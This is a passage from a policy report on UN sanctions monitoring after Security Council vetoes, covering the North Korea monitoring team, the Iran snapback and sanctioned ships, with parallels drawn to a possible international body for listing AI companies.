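The evidence on Russia is more precise. 조 (2026), in *북한 해외 노동 고용 최대 10만1천 명, 책임 물어야*, reports the team's finding that Russia issued 36,413 visas to North Koreans in 2025, about four times as many as the year before, and that 35,839 of them were student visas. Russia has officially issued North Koreans no work visas since 2020. The team concluded that the Russian government uses student visas to disguise labourers, who then work on building sites, on farms and in logging camps. Others make military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan.

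38 North expected in 2025 that the team would report more openly on Russia than the UN panel could, and the team did. 38 North also warned that members might be lenient toward China because they trade heavily with it. The September report has 24 pages on Russia and 12 on China, although most of the workers are in China. That fits the warning, but the members may have better evidence on Russia, and they named China as the largest host of the workers.

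### Warning governments before naming them

Before it published the September report, the team notified 35 governments that it had found North Korean workers on their territory. That is about twice the number of current host countries, probably because the report also covers past hosts. Each government could reply, and the team printed the replies that contained new information or described action the government had taken. If a government later shows that it has investigated or sent workers home, the team can highlight its efforts in a future release or event.

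This gives a small state some reason to answer. An AI monitoring team could use the same step to catch errors before it accused anyone in public. But the existing team wrote only to governments, and its account of the procedure includes no similar notice to the companies it names. A company accused of exceeding a training limit would want to reply itself, especially if its home government had an interest in staying silent.

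### What the reports led to

The September report ends with an annex, at most four of its 73 pages, on actions that resulted from the team's earlier reporting. Outside the annex, two results are easy to trace. A joint advisory on North Korean IT workers, published in July 2026 by IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, refers companies to the team's second report. In October 2026 the European Union, Australia and the United States imposed new sanctions that, according to a joint statement by the members and the EU, build on the team's reporting (Anews' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026)).

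The EU added three people and four entities to its own North Korea sanctions list on 12 October. Ten countries outside the EU, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, promised to align their policies with the EU's, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea*. Together with the EU's 27 members, that makes 37 countries, whereas a UN listing would bind all 193 UN members.

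Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026) reports that the United States listed ten people and one organisation on 28 October. One was Vitold Obertas, a Russian whom the US Treasury accuses of converting nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials. The organisation, the First Financial and Technical Development Center, is a North Korean operation in Russia that earns money from IT workers.

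It is hard to know how much credit the team deserves. The governments that praised its influence are the ones that run it, and the United States, which had already sanctioned a separate IT worker network in March 2026, would probably have continued such sanctions without the team. The October case was also small. The transactions and earnings that the Treasury described total about $8 million, while the team estimates labour income of at least $450 million for 2025 alone.

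### How the team compares with the UN panel

| | UN Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight experts, always including a Russian and a Chinese | Delegates of 11 governments, without Russia or China |
| Authority | A Council resolution, renewed every year | An agreement among the members |
| Evidence | Governments' information, visits, the experts' own inquiries, open sources | Members' information, open sources |
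| Reports | Two a year, on the sanctions as a whole | Three in 23 months, each on one subject |
| UN listings | Could recommend names to the committee | Can recommend names, but has no formal link to the committee |
| Who can end it | Any permanent member, by veto | The members |

The MSMT has no members who challenge its evidence as the panel's Russian and Chinese experts did, so its findings are easier to dismiss as partisan. According to 38 North, however, Russia and China also used their places on the panel and the committee to keep violations by their own companies out of UN reports. Without them, the MSMT is free to report on Russia.

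The MSMT has a weaker claim on other governments' help than the panel had, because the Council urged them to cooperate with the panel but has not done so for the MSMT. 38 North expected neutral governments to ignore the MSMT's requests, because helping would cost them money and might look like taking sides against Russia and China. It thought multinational companies would be more receptive, since they risk losing access to Western banks if they deal with North Korea by mistake. Cloud providers and chipmakers might respond to an AI monitoring team for the same reason, if the countries behind it could cut them off from something they needed.

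The team also covers less than the panel did. If the panel had survived, it would have produced about four general reports by September 2026. None of the team's three reports has concentrated on coal smuggling, the subject of the latest American requests to list ships.

The team has no power to propose UN listings, but the panel had none either. All 11 MSMT members can still propose names, and three of them, Britain, France and the United States, sit permanently on the committee. But they can no longer cite a finding by UN-appointed experts, and China and Russia can object as easily as before.

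### The objections and the members' reply

North Korea rejected the US-led sanctions monitoring team within days of its launch. Foreign Minister Choe Son Hui called it "utterly unlawful and illegitimate" and argued that both the team and the sanctions violate Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, according to JURIST's *North Korea condemns formation of US-led sanctions monitoring team* (2024). Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, but it exempts Chapter VII enforcement measures, such as these sanctions, and does not restrict governments acting outside the UN.

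After the labour report, North Korea's foreign ministry argued that sending workers abroad is a legitimate right under treaties and that no third party may investigate it (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, 2026). Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, however, the Council's ban on employing North Koreans overrides those treaties. An earlier objection from North Korea's mission to the UN is more awkward for the team's members. It said they had formed the team "recklessly" outside the UN system (The Standard, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*).

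In 2024 China made a similar objection to a monitoring body under the General Assembly, and the objection applies more strongly to a team with no UN mandate. In June 2024, before the team existed, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that Russia would not allow anything like the old panel to return in the Council (Sputnik's *Russia Will Not Allow Restoration of Mechanism for Reprimanding North Korea* (2024)).

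The doubts extend beyond governments friendly to North Korea. According to Security Council Report, some Council members appear to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate. It suggested that the team's supporters could add members and explain more about how the team operates. They could also invite its representatives to an informal meeting of Council members. The team currently consists of the United States and its close partners, so adding a government from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia would probably do most to change its image, if one were willing to join.

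The members largely concede the point. They told the Council in their 2025 letter that the team "does not replace the Panel". In September 2026 they urged the Council to restore the panel with its former strength and structure (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*), though Nebenzia had already ruled that out.

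### What governments can do without the Council

A veto cannot stop the MSMT's members from publishing what they know, warning companies, putting their findings before the Council, or sanctioning people and firms under their own laws. But the team depends on its members' continued interest. Early in 2025, an article in 38 North raised the concern that President Trump, who had played down the North Korean threat, might neglect the team. So far the United States has stayed involved, taking part in the September report and the October sanctions.

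The team cannot add a name to the UN list or oblige any other government to act. The EU's new list of seven names and the American list of 11 do not bind anyone in China or Russia, where nearly all the workers are.

A group of governments could set up an AI version of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) without waiting for China or the United States to agree, and that team could name companies in its reports. But the MSMT judges conduct against resolutions that Russia and China voted for and that bind every UN member. Until states agreed on AI limits, an AI team could accuse a foreign company only of breaking the rules of the team's member governments.

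## Has any UN sanctions measure been made proof against a veto?

The Security Council has come closest with the snapback clause in resolution 2231, which it adopted in 2015 to support a nuclear deal with Iran. The clause restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 over the objections of Russia and China, which had no way to veto the return. But the two governments have since blocked most of what the UN needs to oversee the sanctions.

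### How the snapback clause worked

Iran made the deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the five permanent members and Germany. It agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, which produces reactor fuel and, if taken much further, material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would check that Iran kept to the limits. In return, the Council lifted its sanctions on 16 January 2016.

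Under the Council's ordinary rules, restoring the sanctions would have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed even if Iran had plainly broken the deal. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231 avoided this with a different procedure:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of conduct that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. Any Council member can then submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
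3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notice.
4. Unless the Council adopts the draft, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The draft in step 2 needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can therefore veto it, but one that wants them to stay lifted cannot use its veto to stop their return. Some Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* (Sievers and Daws, 2015), an update to their handbook on Council procedure.

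The notifying state did not have to convince anyone else that Iran had broken the deal. Germany could also give notice, but it has no permanent seat and so no veto. To defeat the draft, it would have needed a permanent member to veto it or enough other members to withhold their votes.

The snapback rule resembles the reverse consensus that protects the Ombudsperson's recommendations, which only all 15 members acting together can block. Nine votes could have stopped a snapback if no permanent member objected.

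### What the permanent members gave up

John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned in 2015 that the clause set a precedent that others could use to defeat the American veto. Sievers and Daws disagreed. Each of the five permanent members could have vetoed resolution 2231, so the clause existed only because they all accepted it, and any later clause of the same kind would need their consent again. The Council could not avoid this with a procedural vote, because reducing the veto would require a UN Charter amendment, which all five must ratify.

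Russia and China did not give up much by accepting the snapback clause in 2015. It could revive only the sanctions in six resolutions from 2006 to 2010, all of which they had voted for. It was also due to lapse on 18 October 2025, when the Council was to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019. In August 2020 the United States invoked snapback even though it had left the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

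The remaining parties to the deal, including Britain, France and Germany, argued that the United States no longer had the right to use the clause, and the Council's president agreed. On 19 September 2020 the United States declared that the sanctions were back. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote the same day that he could not proceed because of the uncertainty. The Biden administration dropped the American claim in February 2021.

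The procedure was automatic once a participant gave notice, but someone still had to decide whether the United States was a participant. In practice, that decision fell to the other governments and to the UN officials who would have had to notify member states and reissue the sanctions list.

### Thirty days in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, so they did not have this problem. By 2025 the IAEA had found Iran enriching uranium to 60 percent, against the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, and holding nearly 50 times the 202.8 kilograms allowed. The three governments gave notice on 28 August, 51 days before the clause would have expired. They also offered Iran more time if it resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations.

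South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required draft on 8 September but did not schedule a vote while talks with Iran continued, according to Security Council Report (2025). On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and South Korea and Guyana abstained (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The draft fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if Britain, France and the United States had not voted against it.

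If the Council had been voting on whether to impose sanctions, nine votes would have been just enough to pass the resolution, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. Because it voted instead on whether to keep sanctions lifted, the same split brought them back.

Russia and China then proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. Their draft of 26 September failed by the same vote of four to nine with two abstentions (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). France's representative said that Iran had refused even the minimum asked of it, including openness about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Russia's representative insisted that "there will be no snapback".

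The sanctions returned on 27 September. The next day the UN Secretariat notified member states and reissued the list of people and companies subject to the asset freeze. The restored resolutions also restrict arms deals and Iran's missile programme. One of them, resolution 1737 of 2006, requires Iran to suspend all enrichment, which the deal had allowed up to a limit.

### The argument that the snapback was void

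In letters that Guterres summarised in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), Russia, China and Iran argued that Britain, France and Germany had broken their own commitments under the deal and so could not invoke its penalties. They also said that the three European countries had not completed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Russia wrote that the Joint Commission, the body in which the parties met, had never decided to start that procedure.

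The three European governments replied that they had started it on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day. Britain's representative told the Council that the clause required only a participant's notification.

The wording of paragraph 11 favours the Europeans, because it starts the 30 days when a participant reports what it "believes" to be a breach. The complaint about the Europeans' own conduct is stronger, because in 2020 the same three governments argued that the United States had lost its right to snapback. But the United States had left the deal, while the three governments had stayed in it. Accepting the Russian view would also have made the clause nearly useless, because an accused government can usually find some failing in its accuser.

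Since October 2025 Russia, China and Iran have also argued that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme ended on 18 October 2025, the date on which all provisions of resolution 2231 were to end under its paragraph 8. This argument depends on their other arguments that the snapback was invalid. Paragraph 12 provided that paragraph 8 would itself end when the sanctions returned, so a valid snapback cancelled the expiry date three weeks before it arrived. If the snapback was invalid, the sanctions had never returned, so there were no restored sanctions to expire on that date.

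Resolution 2231 let the notifying state decide what counted as a breach, and the UN Secretariat again had to decide whether to act on the notice. This time it did, and a UN official told the Council in December 2025 that the sanctions had been re-applied. Iran has not accepted this. On 2 December 2026 it objected to Guterres's latest report on resolution 2231, saying he had no mandate to write one (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

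### A committee that two members do not recognise

The snapback also revived the 1737 Committee, which the Council had created in 2006 to oversee the Iran sanctions, and authorised a panel of experts to help it. Before the sanctions returned, analysts had warned that Russia and China might obstruct both the committee and the panel. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback's success by whether the United States and Europe could recreate the panel.

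The panel had a legal mandate for a year but never had a member, because the sanctions committee decides by consensus and Russia and China maintain that the committee no longer exists. In April 2026 they rejected eight candidates the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel, according to diplomats quoted by The National. They also opposed an American request to update entries on the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*.

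Council members disputed even the committee's routine reports to the Council, which are due every 90 days. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, drafted a report that Russia and China objected to. The United States convened the briefing anyway, and Russia and China failed to stop it in a procedural vote. When the next report was due to circulate in late May, China was president and declined to send it out. Colombia circulated it after taking over the presidency in June.

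Colombia tried to end the deadlock over committee chairs, which stems from the same dispute. Under its plan, members would agree verbally on a chair for the Iran committee, the committee would meet to appoint that person, and the Council would then publish the other chairs as usual. Britain, France and the United States had strongly opposed separating the Iran committee from the rest, but they dropped their objection. According to Security Council Report, Russia and China apparently could not accept a plan that required the committee to meet.

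Their refusal has also spared them any inquiry into their own dealings with Iran.

### The veto of September 2026

The restored panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, but the committee's mandate has no end date (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). The United States proposed extending the panel's mandate by a year. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed the proposal, while 11 members voted for it and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

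The Council had split the same way in March over whether to hold the briefing, but that vote was procedural, so Russia and China had no veto and lost.

Russia's 2024 veto ended a working panel of experts on North Korea, but in this case no experts had been appointed. Russia and China had already done the practical damage in the committee, where they could refuse the candidates without a veto. The veto removed the authority to appoint anyone later. It also required the two governments to defend their position before the General Assembly, which debated the veto on 1 October. That may be partly why the United States insisted on a vote it was bound to lose.

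Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called the draft "deeply flawed" and said it had no legal basis because the snapback was illegal. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, replied that Russia and China wanted to suppress reporting on their own activities and that the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)).

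The evidence for a motive is weaker for Iran than for North Korea, where the panel had just reported on Russian arms dealings. Russia had announced its legal objection before the sanctions on Iran returned, and no panel had yet reported. But Russia still had something to lose from a panel, which could have tested US accusations that it was arming Iran. The United States accuses Russia of sending fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and a VOA editorial that gives the US government's views adds attack helicopters in January 2026.

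The IAEA remains the main independent source on Iran's nuclear programme, though its inspectors have been unable to verify the uranium stockpile since the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It does not trace arms shipments or frozen bank accounts.

### Plans for a separate monitoring team

After the vote, France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, said France would study how to make sure the sanctions were enforced. One option, the Associated Press noted, would be to copy the MSMT with a team that included France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

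The American position was less settled. On the day of the veto, the US delegation said it would stop trying to set up a panel within the committee and focus on getting a chair appointed and the list updated (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Two weeks later, US ambassador Mike Waltz told the General Assembly that the United States would keep arguing for a UN panel while "advancing an independent, multilateral panel" of its own (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). He said other countries would be invited but did not explain how the independent panel would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

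No government appears to have launched such a team by early December 2026. It is too early to call this a failure, since the MSMT's founders took five and a half months to announce it after the North Korea panel closed. But an Iran team would start from a weaker position. Russia and China accept that the North Korea sanctions are in force but deny that the Iran sanctions exist. The United States has also been at war with Iran since February 2026, which would give neutral governments another reason to doubt its evidence.

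### Who applies the restored sanctions

Within days of the sanctions' return, the European Union passed regulations to apply them (Iran Watch, 2025). In June 2026 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined France, Britain, the United States, Denmark, Greece and Latvia in urging every UN member to apply them in full (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). The G7, a group of seven large Western-aligned economies, repeated its commitment on 11 November (Sputnik, *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA*, 2026).

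The support of two Gulf states matters more than another promise from the G7 because those states are Iran's neighbours, but these are still statements of intent. China and Russia do not consider themselves bound, and it is unclear what most other UN members do when a listed Iranian company opens an account or ships a cargo. A panel would normally have collected and reported that information.

Britain holds that the sanctions remain "fully in force" and bind every member state whatever happens to the panel (FCDO's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). That is probably legally correct if the snapback was valid. But in the same statement, Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, conceded that the vetoes would make it harder for the Council and the committee to do their work.

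### Delayed appointments elsewhere

Russia and China can argue that the Iran panel had no legal basis, but they cannot argue this about the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic. Yet Locetta complained in September 2026 that members had delayed or refused the appointment of experts to those panels too. She described this as part of a broader effort to weaken monitoring that might implicate Council members or their partners.

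Her account comes from one side of the dispute, and neither panel had stopped working altogether. Between March and June 2026, Council presidents chaired meetings where members discussed both panels' reports. Russia's ambassador had already described the sanctions on the Central African Republic, North Korea, Sudan and South Sudan in August as a "favourite instrument of foreign policy pressure" for some countries (Massoud).

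For a government that wants less scrutiny, blocking appointments to a panel has advantages over vetoing its mandate. A veto is public, but a member objects to a candidate in a closed committee and can present the objection as doubt about the person's qualifications or the panel's regional balance. The panel keeps its mandate, but its seats stay empty.

### One protected decision among many

Resolution 2231 protected only the return of the sanctions from a veto. Each later step followed the Council's ordinary rules or depended on governments' willingness to comply.

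| Step | What it needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the sanctions | Notice from one participant, and no resolution to keep them lifted | They returned on 27 September 2025 |
| A chair for the committee | Agreement of all 15 members | None as of September 2026 |
| Updates to the list | No objection in the committee | Russia and China objected in April 2026 |
| Appointment of experts | No objection in the committee | Russia and China rejected all eight candidates |
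| Renewal of the panel | Nine votes and no veto | Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026 |
| Application of the sanctions | Action by each government | The EU and G7 promise it; Russia and China refuse |

The restored sanctions still matter to governments that want to apply them. A bank in Frankfurt must freeze the same Iranian accounts whether or not a panel exists, and Britain, France or the United States could veto any attempt to lift the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the snapback extended them indefinitely, removing the expiry date that Russia and China had counted on.

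But the clause works only once. If Iran and the United States reach a settlement, the Council would have to pass a new resolution to lift the sanctions, and all five permanent members would have to consent to any new snapback clause. Russia and China agreed to the first one when they expected the deal to last. Anyone who wanted a similar clause for AI would need their consent now that they have seen what it can do.

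## Do UN listings restrain the people and firms they name?

UN listings most affect people and companies that need banks and ports in countries that apply the lists, and have much less effect on those that can keep trading through countries that don't apply them. The best statistics on UN sanctions stop in 2014, and most of the evidence since then concerns ships that trade with North Korea.

### Results from 63 episodes

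Targeted sanctions restrict particular people, companies or goods, whereas comprehensive sanctions cut off a whole economy. The main study of the UN's targeted sanctions is by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials whose leading members included Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho. Its database covers every set of targeted sanctions the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014, according to *Targeted Sanctions*, a page of the Graduate Institute in Geneva, where Biersteker worked.

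Some sanctions regimes lasted more than 20 years, so the researchers divided the 23 regimes into 63 episodes and judged each episode separately. A new episode usually began when a Council resolution changed the type, target or purpose of the sanctions. North Korea's three episodes began in 2006, 2009 and 2013.

Under the codebook of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), researchers assessed whether the sanctions in each episode coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained it by raising its costs, or signalled that it had broken an international norm. For each purpose, they rated the outcome from 1 to 5 and the UN sanctions' contribution to it from 0 to 5. Sanctions counted as effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. A contribution of 3 meant that the sanctions reinforced other measures. For constraint, an outcome of 4 required only higher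 costs and minor changes of strategy, so a group could continue much of its banned activity and still count as effectively constrained.

Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, gives the results:

| Result | Coercing | Constraining | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

The sanctions were most effective at constraining terrorist groups and their backers, succeeding in two-thirds of episodes. According to Biersteker, Al-Qaida almost lost the ability to move money across borders through ordinary banks after 2001. The United States was also fighting the group and pursuing its money in those years, so the UN list was not the only cause.

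The sanctions were not effective for any purpose in the seven episodes aimed at the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran. They may still have had some effect, since the researchers rated how well they constrained North Korea as mixed from 2009 onwards.

These figures are weak evidence about listings in particular because the researchers scored whole episodes, of which 87 percent included an arms embargo and 73 percent included sanctions on named people or entities. The UN also never acted alone. Regional organisations had their own sanctions in 77 percent of episodes, and someone used military force in 55 percent. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) describes isolating the UN's contribution as the most difficult part of the analysis.

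The scores also depend on judgement. The 2012 report, which covered 56 episodes, put the success rate for constraint at 42 percent, compared with 27 percent in the final data. Adding seven episodes could not lower the rate that much, so the researchers must also have lowered the scores of some episodes.

Finally, they judged effectiveness as of January 2014, but the UN added most of the names on the North Korea list in 2016 or later. Those listings have not made North Korea give up its weapons. In April 2026 the head of the IAEA reported "very serious" advances in its nuclear programme and estimated its arsenal at a few dozen warheads, according to Security Council Report. The country might have built more without the sanctions, but nobody can measure that.

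### From the UN list to a bank

A UN listing binds a bank only once the bank's government has written the list into national law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, presses governments to do this quickly. Its Recommendation 6, on terrorism, requires countries to freeze the assets of people and groups on the 1267 list "without delay" and to ensure that nobody makes funds available to them, directly or indirectly (CFATF's *Recommendation 6*, a copy kept by the Task Force's Caribbean affiliate). Recommendation 7 requires the same for names listed under resolution 1718, including those that the Council writes into its own resolutions (CFATF's *Recommendation 7*).

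FATF standards are not treaties, but the FATF and its affiliates review how well countries apply them, and the FATF can put countries that do badly on its own public lists. Even so, the sanctions specialist Rietbroek summarises a review of 59 jurisdictions, which found that only 34 percent put the UN's weapons-related listings into effect without delay. In the others, a listed company could have had time to empty its accounts. The review also found that businesses outside finance had a poor or unclear understanding of their duties under these listings in 70 percent of cases. The FATF counts lawyers and accountants among these businesses, and they often set up the companies that listed people hide behind.

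An AI treaty body could ask the FATF for a similar recommendation on AI violators, and banks could screen for them with the systems they already have. No comparable body reviews how well governments supervise chip sellers or cloud companies, so the treaty would have to create one.

### Who reports to the committee

The UN Security Council asks governments to tell its 1718 Committee how they are applying its resolutions on North Korea. The committee's report for 2018 gives the number of replies on five of those resolutions, out of a possible 193 for each.

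| Resolution | Adopted | Months until the count | States reporting | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2270 | March 2016 | 33 | 111 | 58% |
| 2321 | November 2016 | 25 | 102 | 53% |
| 2371 | August 2017 | 16 | 84 | 44% |
| 2375 | September 2017 | 15 | 83 | 43% |
| 2397 | December 2017 | 12 | 66 | 34% |

Fewer states reported on each successive resolution, but mostly because governments had less time to reply to the later ones. About 11 months after the March 2016 resolution, 76 states had reported on it, compared with 66 a year after the December 2017 resolution. Measured over these similar periods, the drop is ten states, not 45. Governments may also have grown tired of reporting, since the Council passed all five resolutions within 22 months.

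The low totals are more informative than the decline. A year after the Council adopted resolution 2397, which tightened the limits on fuel and the rules on ships, about two-thirds of UN members had not reported how they were carrying it out. But a report is only a government's own account. A government can file one and still let a listed ship refuel, and a small state that files nothing may have no North Korean business to stop.

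### New names, old ships

The consortium's 2012 report lists the usual ways to evade UN sanctions, including front companies, trade through third countries, disguised ships, stockpiles and relatives' bank accounts. North Korean ships have recently used several of these methods.

In December 2017 the 1718 Committee listed a cargo ship called the Rung Ra 2. According to VOA, the same ship was broadcasting its position off China's Shandong peninsula on 3 October 2026 under the name Paekyangsan. Another North Korean vessel, the tanker Kum Ryong 3, apparently changed its name and radio identification number from one day to the next that month. However, every merchant ship has an International Maritime Organization (IMO) number that stays the same when its name or flag changes. A port official can use this number to recognise a ship, provided that the ship broadcasts the correct one and the official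 is willing to check.

Some listed ships avoid ports altogether. VOA's *Two UN-sanctioned North Korean tankers spotted repeatedly off China* reports that in October 2026 two listed tankers, the Nam San 8 and the Chon Ma San, appeared near the Chinese ports of Ningbo and Zhoushan, an area known for illegal ship-to-ship cargo transfers. Neil Watts, a former member of the UN panel, told VOA that transfers at sea let them "skirt around the consequences of their designation". Resolution 2397 requires states to seize suspect ships in their ports but only permits them to do so in their territorial waters, so China could leave the tankers alone without clearly breaking that rule. China did not answer VOA's questions.

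Other ships in the trade have never been on the list. The Open Source Centre linked six of them to at least 18 voyages carrying North Korean coal and iron ore, 17 of which ended in Chinese ports, according to gCaptain's *U.S. moves to designate six ships in UN bid*. Some broadcast false positions in Russian ports while loading in North Korea. The cargoes may have been worth more than $33 million. In June 2026 a human rights group in Seoul reported that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded without UN monitoring (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The timing is consistent with the lapse in monitoring causing the rebound, but Chinese demand and looser Chinese enforcement could produce the same rise.

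### The Prada

On 22 July 2026, South Korea said it had detained one of those six ships, the Sophia, now called the Prada. The ship had changed its identity several times. Shim's *South Korea detains Tanzania-flagged ship over North sanctions* reports that it sailed as the Huataisahn until 2020 and became the Sophia in 2024. The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* reports that it falsely claimed to be registered in Guyana in 2025 and now flies Tanzania's flag. Its owner is a shell company in the Marshall Islands, and its manager is in Hong Kong.

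Satellite images show the ship loading coal at the North Korean port of Nampo in September and December 2024. Chinese port officials inspected it in November 2024 and recorded 20 deficiencies. A year later, Russian inspectors found 65, which were resolved within six days. Inspections of this kind normally deal with safety. The port ban did not apply to the ship because it was not on the UN list.

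The Prada had been in the South Korean port of Pyeongtaek since March, though reports differ on whether it arrived on the 13th or the 21st and whether it came on its own or the authorities brought it in. The foreign ministry said its investigation had confirmed that the ship took part in banned activities and called the detention "a follow-up measure under the resolutions" (The Korea Herald's *S. Korea detains cargo vessel over UN sanctions violations involving N. Korea*).

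The Prada is one of seven ships that the United States proposed for listing in December 2025. On 29 May 2026, ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service published the names and IMO numbers of all seven and urged the committee to act. The *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "Sophia/Prada" under the number 1079345. By 29 May the ship had spent two months in Pyeongtaek.

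South Korea could act before any listing because the Council's resolutions ban the coal trade itself and require states to seize ships in their ports that they reasonably suspect of taking part. A listing would have mattered more in China and Russia, where it would have obliged ports to turn the ship away without having to investigate. An AI treaty could likewise let governments impound smuggled chips as soon as they had evidence, and use the list to alert countries that had not investigated for themselves.

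Seizures like this are rare. South Korea had not acted against a ship over these sanctions since March 2024. A US government memorandum signed on 20 November 2026 says Cambodia has seized three vessels with North Korean cargo, but gives no names or dates (The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026)). The memorandum cites the seizures as a reason to keep giving Cambodia aid, so its drafters had a motive to present them favourably.

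The delay over the seven ships is specific to North Korea. The Libya sanctions committee added a ship to its list on 24 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026).

### Would a listing restrain an AI company?

An AI company would in some ways be easier to restrain than most of the UN's targets. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and when do sanctions work?* reviews studies of economic sanctions on countries and reports that they achieve their goals in about a third of cases, but in almost half when trade with the countries imposing them exceeds 10 percent of the target's economy. Embargoes also hurt more when the target cannot replace the goods. To train a leading model, a company must buy large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, or rent them from a cloud provider. A company that rented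 all its chips could lose access to them on the day it was listed.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk consider ideological targets almost impossible to coerce, and they find that targets comply more readily with narrow demands. Most AI companies want revenue, and "stop this training run" is a narrow demand. A freeze would also cut a company off from paying customers and make it hard to pay salaries, but it could harm bystanders, such as a hospital that relied on the company's models. The FATF faced a similar problem with charities, and in June 2026 it updated Recommendation 6 to better support humanitarian work, ANI (2026) reported.

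Sanctions work best when the target does not expect them, because a target with warning can stockpile supplies. An AI company could buy chips while the treaty body was still hearing its case and keep using them after the listing. The 1718 Committee took eight months to list the Jie Shun after the panel published its findings on the ship. In that time, a company could finish a training run and copy the model to another country.

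Companies are also harder to track than ships. A renamed ship keeps its IMO number, but the founders of a listed company could register a new company with a new number, hire the same staff and rent computing power under the new name. The ownership rule in the UN freeze would cover the new company only if investigators could connect it to the old one. The nearest equivalent to an IMO number would be a permanent identifier on each chip, which would keep a data centre's hardware traceable whoever claimed to own it.

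How much a listing restrained an AI company would probably depend most on the company's home country. Since mid-2023, Russian ships that were already under sanctions have carried between 8 and 11 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea to Russia, according to Open Source Centre findings cited by Security Council Report. Neither government wanted to stop the trade, so no listing interrupted it. If its own government ignored a listing, a leading American or Chinese AI company would lose foreign business and perhaps some of its chip supply, but it could still find banks, data centres, engineers and customers at home and continue to train models there.

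## How do other treaty bodies name violators when a powerful member objects?

Several bodies outside the Security Council can name a violator against a powerful member's wishes, because they settle disagreements by vote or adopt a ruling unless everyone opposes it. Where a body needs consensus, the accused state has usually been able to block a finding against it. Some states that lost a vote have still successfully resisted the consequences.

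The lists kept by regional fisheries bodies are the closest match to an AI violator list because they name individual vessels. Each vessel has a flag state that is supposed to control it, much as an AI company has a home government, and the flag state often sits on the body that decides whether to list the vessel.

### The Russian ship that stayed off the list

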